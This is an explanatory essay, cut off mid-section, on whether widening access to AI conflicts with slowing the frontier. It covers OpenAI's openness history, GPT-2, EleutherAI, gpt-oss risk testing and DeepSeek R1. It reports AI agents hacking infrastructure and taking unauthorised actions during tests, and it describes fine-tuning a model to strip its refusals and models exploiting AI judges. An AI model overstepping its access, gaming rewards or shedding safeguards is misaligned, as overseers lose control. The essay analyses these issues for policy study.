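# Does opening AI research tools to everyone conflict with caution about advancing AI?

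## What do "democratising AI" and "caution at the frontier" mean?

"Democratising AI" commonly refers to putting artificial intelligence within reach of more people. "Caution at the frontier" means keeping the most capable AI systems from improving faster than anyone can make them safe. Many AI developers profess both aims. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that OpenAI, the company he runs, wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He also expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Each phrase covers several different things, so whether a company can keep both promises depends on what it means by them.

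### Four senses of "democratisation"

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, sorted the ways in which AI companies use the word and arrived at four.

Democratising *use* means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Stability AI, for example, promoted its image generator Stable Diffusion as a way for billions of people to make art within seconds. Democratising *development* means helping more people to design and build AI. Over a year, more than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French government paid for it. Democratising *profits* means sharing the money AI makes more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, an AI firm would bind itself in advance to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever passed, say, 1% of the world's economic output.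 Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about AI, including who may use what. Meta has piloted a version in which a representative sample of the public hears from experts and then deliberates on a policy question.

Democratising governance can conflict with the other three aims. For example, an AI tool for discovering drugs can also find new toxins for chemical weapons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having it. If the public could decide, it might well vote to license the tool to only a handful of laboratories. That would democratise governance but restrict use, though the resulting medicines could still reach everyone. Seger and colleagues put governance first in such cases because they think wide access is only worth having if the people it affects want it.

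In practice, companies mostly make the choice themselves. Emad Mostaque, while head of Stability AI, defended open release as a guard against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the technology. Seger and colleagues point out that this was an argument for spreading control of AI, and that it did not settle who should make such a large decision.

Some supporters of democratising AI development want it because it would speed up AI progress, which puts it in tension with caution at the frontier. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has called for hundreds of millions or even billions of people to be able to use AI, because technology companies cannot imagine all the valuable uses alone. Seger and colleagues warn against assuming that faster is better, since safety measures may not keep up.

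The word is vaguer in research papers. For *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues searched papers from leading venues in machine learning (ML) and natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language) for words containing "democra". After removing irrelevant hits, such as the names of political organisations, they coded 916 excerpts from 506 papers by hand. Of the 213 papers in which democratisation was a theme, 59% did not state what would cause it and 75% did not state its goal. The causes given were typically savings in computing power, time or cost.

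Those percentages rest on one annotator's reading of single sentences, which might miss explanations elsewhere in a paper. The team therefore read 30 of the papers in full, and found no developed account of what was being democratised and no plan for doing it. The sample ends in November 2023 and leaves out company statements, some of which are more explicit. Altman, for example, uses "democratization" to mean both access for everyone and democratic decisions about AI.

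Both research teams broadly advise writers to say "access" when they mean access. *Widening access* means letting more people use, study or modify existing capabilities.

### What a developer can release, and what it can take back

An AI model is a program that has learned how to respond from data. What it has learned sits in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes a range from fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can touch, to fully open ones. Papers and training code appear there separately, as components that help other people build a copy. Put on a single scale, the options look like this:

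| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | Rebuild the technique, given the skill, data and computing power | Nothing |
| Code and tools | Run, change and reuse the software, including to train other models | Future versions only |
| Hosted access, through an app or a programming interface | Send the model requests and, with an interface, build it into other software | Access, for one user or for everyone |
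| Fine-tuning service | Train the model further on chosen examples without receiving its weights | Access, including to the customised versions |
| Open weights | Download, run, study and modify the model, and pass it on | Nothing that people have already copied |
| Fully open model | All of that, and also inspect the training data and repeat the training | Nothing that people have already copied |

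*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or skills. When a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, it runs on the developer's servers, as ordinary hosted use does. The developer can therefore watch for risky activity, limit how many requests a user makes, and revoke access.

All of that ends when the developer releases the weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a guide to the subject that a developer cannot close a model after opening it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), websites that host models can take one down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can put it up again. The developer also cannot make users install a fix, and users who hold the weights can fine-tune away the safeguards that made the model refuse harmful requests.

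Even with hosted access, users can keep the model's answers, and the developer can't take them back. Someone who has collected enough answers can use them for *distillation*, even after the developer has closed their account. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.

Developers' limits on access to their models also do not always hold. Seger and colleagues report that Google researchers published a method for generating images of chosen subjects but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Within 11 days, one person had rebuilt the method to run on Stable Diffusion and released the result. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network. Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to Stable Diffusion first and release the weights later, but according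 to Solaiman, the weights leaked on day 12.

Openness can also give people less access than it seems to. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish releasing a component from people being able to use it in practice, which depends on their resources, how technically usable the component is, and how useful it is to them. The weights of a very large model are of little direct use to someone with only a laptop. Outsiders can in principle repeat the training of a fully open model, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

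People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong, since most developers who release weights withhold the training data and code. Researchers also disagree about which models count as fully open. Solaiman treats BLOOM as fully open, while Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence restricts how people may use it.

*AI research tools* fall at almost every point on this scale. The term covers any software, service or model that people use to do AI research, such as training code, a fine-tuning service or an agent that runs experiments (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own).

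### Caution, its grounds and its forms

The *frontier* is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, together with the research that produces the next systems. A model can leave the frontier without changing, because more capable systems overtake it. *Advancing the frontier* means building a system more capable than any that exists, or finding a method that lets others build one.

People who urge caution about advancing AI usually give two reasons. One is misuse, which means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. More capable systems could let people do more damage, but the risk that a particular release adds, called its *marginal risk*, depends on what people could already do without it.

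The other is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. For this to happen, they say, a system must be capable enough to undermine oversight, it must tend to use its abilities that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind.

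Two incidents that summer gave evidence of this danger. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal test, and that Claude Mythos 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Neither incident left a system beyond anyone's control. But both happened in testing, so a developer can face this danger before releasing anything to the public, whereas misuse requires a user.

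In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names both dangers, along with serious economic disruption. He argues that capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. Slowing down is only one form of caution. A developer can decline to build a system, build it later, keep its methods unpublished, or keep the finished system to itself.

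Not building is the most demanding of these. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, and concludes that if so, nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for at least a temporary pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. He wants the pause to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

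Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that AI's benefits are great, that it can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He favours building later, or *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve without stopping development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a 2026 open letter asking the US government to help make such a slowdown possible.

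The delays so far have been short. Nolan reports that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic did so for several weeks. In November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called this delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

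The remaining forms of caution concern what a lab publishes or releases. In 2023 Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back for safety research, and began to offer it to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best publicly known systems had narrowed.

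OpenAI had tried a gentler version in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing it in four sizes over nine months while studying the possible harms. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but he credits it with leading OpenAI to its later policy of releasing systems step by step, so that society can adjust to each level of capability before the next arrives.

### Two decisions

A developer, or a government that regulates one, faces two decisions: how capable a system to build, and who gets it and in what form. Choosing not to build a system, or to build it later, is part of the first decision, and most limits on release are part of the second. Publication is harder to classify. Publishing a paper shares knowledge that its authors already have, which looks like widening access, but if the method lets a reader build something more capable than any existing system, publishing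 it also advances the frontier. Anthropic's handling of the first Claude is a similar case, because the company was cautious partly out of concern that showing off a frontier capability might speed up other people's work.

Two decisions are *separable* when either can change without changing the outcome of the other. If decisions about access and the pace of frontier work are separable, a company could give everyone its existing systems while slowing work on the next ones. If they are not, widening access would also speed up frontier work somewhat, or slowing frontier work would cause some people to lose access. How far can developers and governments make the two decisions separately?

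## Can a lab widen access without advancing the frontier?

A lab can widen access without advancing the frontier by releasing only what other developers can already match. More people can then use an existing capability, but the most capable AI does not improve. OpenAI defended its gpt-oss models in roughly these terms in August 2025. It had started ten years earlier with a different plan, to advance AI and share the results.

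### OpenAI's promise to advance AI and share it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to advance AI in whatever way would most benefit humanity. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world, and it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that phrase as ending "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

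OpenAI soon gave away research tools. In April 2016 it released OpenAI Gym, a set of standard environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots, in which researchers could train and compare programs that learn by trial and error. Universe followed in December and let such programs practise on ordinary games and websites. Neither tool contained a powerful AI system, so releasing them to everyone didn't hand over a frontier capability, though researchers could use them to try to develop one.

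Sharing research is harder to reconcile with caution once a lab leads the field, because its publications may then help someone build a more capable system. Such a lab can be cautious only by discovering less or publishing less.

Clark (2018), testifying to the US Congress for OpenAI that April, presented the company's new Charter. In it, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The Charter provided for slowing down in one situation. If another safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

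The retreat also appears in OpenAI's tax returns, which *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares year by year. In 2016 the company wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped that sentence in 2018. In 2021 it changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to building and deploying safe AI itself. By February 2023, according to Chatham House, the company was writing that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness".

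Safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive. Chatham House reports that critics suspect AI companies of closing their models partly to protect their market value. Whatever its motives, OpenAI narrowed access while still trying to lead. That is some evidence that a lab can decide how widely to share its models separately from whether to advance the frontier, although people who want wide access and a slower frontier are asking for roughly the reverse of what OpenAI did.

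### GPT-2, a frontier model released in stages

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write coherent paragraphs and achieved the best results yet on many language modelling tests. OpenAI described the work in a paper but withheld the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

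OpenAI then released the model in four sizes. Developers measure size in parameters, most of which are weights. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the company released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November.

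OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped that releasing the model in stages would give it time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adapt. OpenAI openly doubted this approach. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) quotes it as being "not sure that it is the right decision today", and criticizes it for not specifying how much fake text would do serious harm.

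Some researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision and argued against the widespread assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

A few others followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face decided not to release the large version of GPT-2, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar model, GROVER, according to the timeline in OpenAI's August 2019 *GPT-2* follow-up. Connor Leahy, then a student, built his own copy of GPT-2 but decided not to publish it, partly because others persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent.

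OpenAI announced the last release in *GPT-2* (2019). It acknowledged that others had published larger language models since August, but kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussions of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that a determined group could build such a model without waiting for a release.

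A version half the size of the full model had been public for over two months by then, so the lack of misuse gives some support to Altman's later view that the worry was misplaced. But the lack of misuse could also be a result of the delay, so it cannot show how much the delay achieved.

The stages had little effect on the pace of progress, because OpenAI had already moved the frontier by building the model and describing it publicly in February, before the first stage began. The schedule determined only who could have the larger versions and how long OpenAI could still change its mind. By November, when anyone could download the full model, a larger one was already available, so waiting had put the release behind the frontier.

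### Copying GPT-3

OpenAI never released the weights of its next language model, GPT-3, which it described in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's servers.

That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Biderman told the US Senate in a statement on the group's behalf that the founders felt OpenAI's decision had stifled research on the technology's capabilities, limitations and biases. EleutherAI published a large training dataset at the end of 2020 and the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

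Leahy made the case for the project in 2021, in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*. He considered AI safety one of the most important problems, if not the most important, and argued, on the basis of four claims, that releasing a copy of GPT-3 would help solve it.

*Safety research needs large models.* Leahy thought the first AI to transform the world might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing language models. If so, researchers could begin studying the danger early, but only if they had the weights, because they cannot examine a model's inner workings through a hosted service. They would also need large models, since some abilities aren't noticeable in smaller ones. He cited few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples.

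The point about weights is hard to dispute. The point about size is a problem for the project, because GPT-NeoX-20B was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. A copy that lags further behind the frontier is less able to help anyone advance, but researchers can also learn less from it about abilities that appear only in the largest models. A lab that releases old capabilities for safety research has to accept some of that loss.

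*Models of this size are not catastrophically dangerous.* Leahy argued that GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. He would not have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. His argument therefore supports releasing copies of existing models but does not justify opening whatever a lab builds next.

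GPT-3's record was weaker evidence than he made it sound, because OpenAI had offered only hosted access, with safeguards that an open copy would lack. Still, no catastrophe followed when developers released open models of that size.

Leahy attributed more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3's release to the paper, because it proved that making a known kind of model bigger would work. "The only secret was that it was possible," he wrote. OpenAI had estimated that it was at most about six months ahead of anyone copying the model, and companies such as Google, Huawei and Naver were already building large models. Leahy also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all of the damage, and he thought it was futile to try to keep the technology from them.

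The claim that the GPT-3 paper had already released the capability bears most directly on the frontier, where it is fairly convincing. The organisations best placed to build something beyond GPT-3 could train their own models and did not need a smaller copy from volunteers. The claim is much less convincing for everyone else, because the paper did not provide the capability to someone who could download a model but not train one. Leahy wrote that if volunteers with donated computing power could put such a model together, just about anyone could, but EleutherAI never reached GPT-3's size. BLOOM, which Chatham House calls comparable to GPT-3, took a large, publicly funded effort and came out in July 2022, two years after the paper.

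*Delay does not fix the underlying weakness.* Leahy argued that language models were only the latest tool for spreading falsehoods, and that society needed to study such attacks and build defences against them. He compared the models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned even though it made pictures easy to fake. He also accused large companies of security theatre, because they gave up little by putting a model behind a paid service and calling that a contribution to safety.

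OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release to allow time to help people learn to recognise fake text. Withholding a model does not itself teach anyone to do this, and OpenAI never claimed it would. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what people did with the time.

Leahy's position changed more than once. He withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, then argued for open release in 2021. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that kept its research private by default, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is compatible with his essay, since a person can oppose building a new frontier system and still favour copying an old one. Conjecture's secrecy is harder to reconcile with the essay. Keeping research private makes most sense if even a small group's publications can help others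 to advance, and in 2021 he treated that effect as negligible.

### gpt-oss and the test for being behind

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model had 117 billion parameters and performed about as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models, but could run on a single high-end graphics processor. Altman told Fortune (2025) that the aim was "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible".

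He had hesitated at first, saying in July that the models needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The company published the main results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as a capable attacker could. Developers had usually judged an open model's danger by how often it refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure when anyone can retrain the model. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, who could improve an existing model but not build one of this quality from scratch.

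They first trained the model further with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Next, they made two specialised versions. For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it expert material on laboratory work, including protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

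OpenAI compared the results with its threshold for "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged that o3, one of its strongest hosted models at the time, fell below this threshold. The team also tested the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down, but lower on the rest of OpenAI's tests. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was close to at least one of the Chinese models on most of OpenAI's tests, but clearly ahead of all three on a new test of troubleshooting experiments.

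The hacking version scored below o3 throughout, and neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. Some of the researchers' choices made that conclusion safer. For example, they did not retrain the Chinese models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated what gpt-oss added. Other choices may have led them to underestimate what gpt-oss added. Their training data was limited, their supporting software was simple, and they did not try restoring the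 biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

A model behind the frontier can still be very close to it. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the best models, including open ones, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance on the test of laboratory know-how.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, in deciding whether to release the model, the company asked whether an attacker could push it to High capability and whether releasing it would significantly advance biological capabilities among *open* models. The company concluded that the release would not significantly advance them, because other open models already scored nearly as well on most tests.

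That answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained version generally beat. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI found that they had closed most of the gap. The same model could therefore advance the open frontier if released one month but not if released the next. As with GPT-2, other developers' releases made OpenAI's release easier to defend.

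If every developer reasons this way, the standard can gradually rise. Suppose each new open model is allowed to score two points higher than the best one before it. After ten releases, open models could score 20 points higher, although no single release made much difference. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and advised developers to consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, as well as what it adds.

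The ability most relevant to the pace of AI is doing AI research, and OpenAI tested that least. It ran gpt-oss on tasks such as reproducing published AI papers, and found that o3 and o4-mini did best overall. But it did not train a version to be as good as possible at this work, as it had for biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues' reason was that the model was far from High capability in this area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. This is plausible for a model weaker than o3 and o4-mini, but it is a judgement that OpenAI did not test.

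OpenAI asked three groups of outside experts to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI, which kept the decision to release for itself, acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

The gpt-oss release still comes closest to cleanly separating the decision to widen access from the decision to advance the frontier. OpenAI released the weights and the software for running them but kept the training data and training code, so people got a capability without everything needed to produce the next one. Opening this older capability widened access without slowing the frontier, since OpenAI launched GPT-5, its more capable hosted model, two days later.

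### The objection to opening only what is behind

Capability and access can combine in four ways. Because the frontier moves, each example below belongs to a particular date.

| | Closed (hosted access only) | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| **At the frontier** | GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, December 2025, in reasoning |
| **Behind the frontier** | o3-mini, August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 |

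DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open model, is at the frontier only in some domains. Zhang reports that it scored higher than GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests and matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Its release shows that a developer can open a leading model if it wants to.

American companies were moving away from that choice by 2025. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes an unspoken consensus to open models behind the frontier and keep cutting-edge ones closed. Meta, long the best-known American advocate of open models, had delayed its largest one, Llama Behemoth, and suggested it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls.

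The essay objects that this practice leaves everyone dependent on a few companies for the best AI, which it calls digital feudalism. People who only rent a model cannot examine it for hidden faults, adapt it fully to their own work, or keep their data from its owner. Openness also has practical value. Developers had by then shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. The essay argues that because the evidence of catastrophic risk was thin, governments should allow open release by default and restrict it only where a model poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce.

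Defenders of the practice can answer that the exclusion is temporary. A developer can open its best system later, once newer systems have surpassed it and the developer knows more about how people use it. Waiting matters because mistakes at the frontier are the hardest to foresee and, with open weights, impossible to undo. The essay accepts that risks are better understood behind the frontier and that the controls on closed models measurably reduce several kinds of harm.

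The evidence has also changed since August 2025, when the essay's claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was still defensible. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. It later kept another model, Mythos, from general release because of its hacking abilities. These cases make it harder to treat caution about the newest models as speculation, though they do not prove that open release would have led to disaster.

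Widening access in this way does more to spread the use of AI than control over it. Even a short delay is a problem for someone who needs the best system now, perhaps to compete with a company that has it, and each company still decides how long the delay lasts. Hosted access lets more people use a system, but only on the owner's terms. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that when Altman speaks of spreading power, he means giving people access to advanced AI, and does not mention a wide range of competing providers. OpenAI could provide that access and still be one of the few companies that control advanced AI.

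Opening frontier models would not remove this problem either, because hardly anyone can afford to build them. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few well-funded firms may be able to, and that they may not keep sharing their work. As a fallback, it suggests that governments could require developers to have outsiders test a frontier model before release, share the findings with public safety institutes and document their reasons for releasing it. Under such a rule, a company could no longer decide who gets access entirely in private, but it could still open a frontier model if the tests gave no strong reason against it.

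## Does open release speed up the frontier?

Even a model that is behind the frontier can change how fast the frontier moves, because other developers react to its release. They may copy its methods to build something better. They may work faster because a free rival threatens their sales. Or they may invest less, because being first is less profitable if someone will soon give away something nearly as good.

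Open release would speed up the frontier if it led developers to copy released work or made the leaders hurry, but it would slow the frontier if it reduced investment. Researchers have measured some of the steps by which copying would have this effect. The evidence that open models make leaders hurry is mostly company statements, and the claim that openness reduces investment still rests almost entirely on economic reasoning.

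### What DeepSeek disclosed with R1

Copying a method advances the frontier only if the method is new to some lab that could build a better system than any that exists, and that lab would not soon have found it anyway. The best-documented recent case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI already offered one, o1, but had not explained how it trained the model.

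DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and of several smaller models distilled from it, along with a paper describing the method. DeepSeek did not release the training data or the training code.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained only to predict text. They gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result and programming tasks with a set of tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and simple rules scored each answer on whether it was correct and followed the required format, not on the reasoning behind it. The team avoided using a second AI model as the judge, because a model trained for long against such a judge tends to learn to exploit its mistakes.

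The training then compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far the model can shift at each step. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

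This technique, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It saves a lot of memory and computing power because it doesn't need the additional model that the usual alternative uses to estimate how well each answer is likely to do. That model is often about as large as the one being trained.

DeepSeek ran the process for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each to produce an experimental model called R1-Zero. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without being shown how. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning.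 R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, so the simpler process used for R1-Zero had produced nearly all of the mathematical ability.

This training was also cheap, costing $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the underlying model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### Followers copied R1 within days

A week after the release, Hugging Face started a project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had withheld. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* reports that by the end of the project's first week, GRPO was in a public training library and anyone could run it with a few lines of code. A project called TinyZero had reproduced R1-Zero's self-correction in a small model for less than $30. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had seen reasoning emerge in a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters.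 Other groups were publishing collections of worked answers, one with 114,000 examples, for training smaller models.

These projects reproduced the mechanism on a small scale, which is much easier than reproducing R1. In May 2026, the public code page for Hugging Face's *Open R1* still described the full reproduction as a work in progress.

R1 had a broad influence on published research. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said other researchers were trying to extend the method beyond mathematics and coding.

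There is less evidence that R1 helped the leading labs. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had found ideas similar to the ones behind o1. Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates what OpenAI has done with o1", according to *Dario Amodei — On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a set of notes on his January 2025 essay. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* reports that he judged DeepSeek to have come close to American models seven to ten months older. Both men compete with DeepSeek and had reason to play down its work. But o1 was on sale before R1 appeared, so OpenAI plausibly learned little from R1's central idea.

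Leading labs may have gained more from DeepSeek's methods for saving computing power. Amodei expected other companies to adopt any that American labs had not already found. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said of DeepSeek, "They have advances that we will hope to implement in our systems," according to Fortune (2025).

Meta was well placed to turn DeepSeek's cheap, published methods into a frontier model. It planned to have 1.3 million graphics processors by the end of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*. Yet Goldman's *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (2026) describes Meta falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic during 2025. DeepSeek's methods and many chips were not enough to put Meta in front, though one company's bad year may have had other causes.

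R1 clearly helped followers advance, but no public evidence shows that it helped the leaders much. Closed labs seldom reveal which published methods they use, so such evidence would be hard to find even if the effect were large. Helping followers can also affect the frontier later, because a follower may catch up, as DeepSeek had in reasoning by December 2025, and then start to lead.

### Where better methods come from

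A published method matters more to the frontier if progress depends on ideas than if it depends on computing power. Two research teams have tried to measure how much each contributes.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The team removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same quality. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all the tested ones together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

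Most of the remaining gain that the team could explain came from two ideas that become more valuable as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other, Chinchilla scaling, corrected how developers divided computing between a bigger model and more training data. For models of the size common in 2023, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7. These factors multiply, so the team compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two ideas make up 88% of the total.

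Both ideas were published, the transformer by Google researchers in 2017 and Chinchilla scaling by DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, in 2022. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer and for a time led the field with them. So a published method has greatly advanced the frontier at least once. But the transformer was a new idea from a leading lab, whereas OpenAI was already using R1's central idea.

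Publishing an idea of this kind may also help leading labs more than anyone else. In the team's experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design at a modest quality target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. A leading lab will get more out of the same paper than a university will, because its training runs are larger. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a commercial model, so the factor of 352 is an extrapolation and may not be exact.

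Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, after both of those ideas had become public. They predicted a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from the amount of computing used to train it, its release date and its developer. The release date captures improvements that developers had in common, while the developer's identity captures private know-how, the "secret sauce" of the title.

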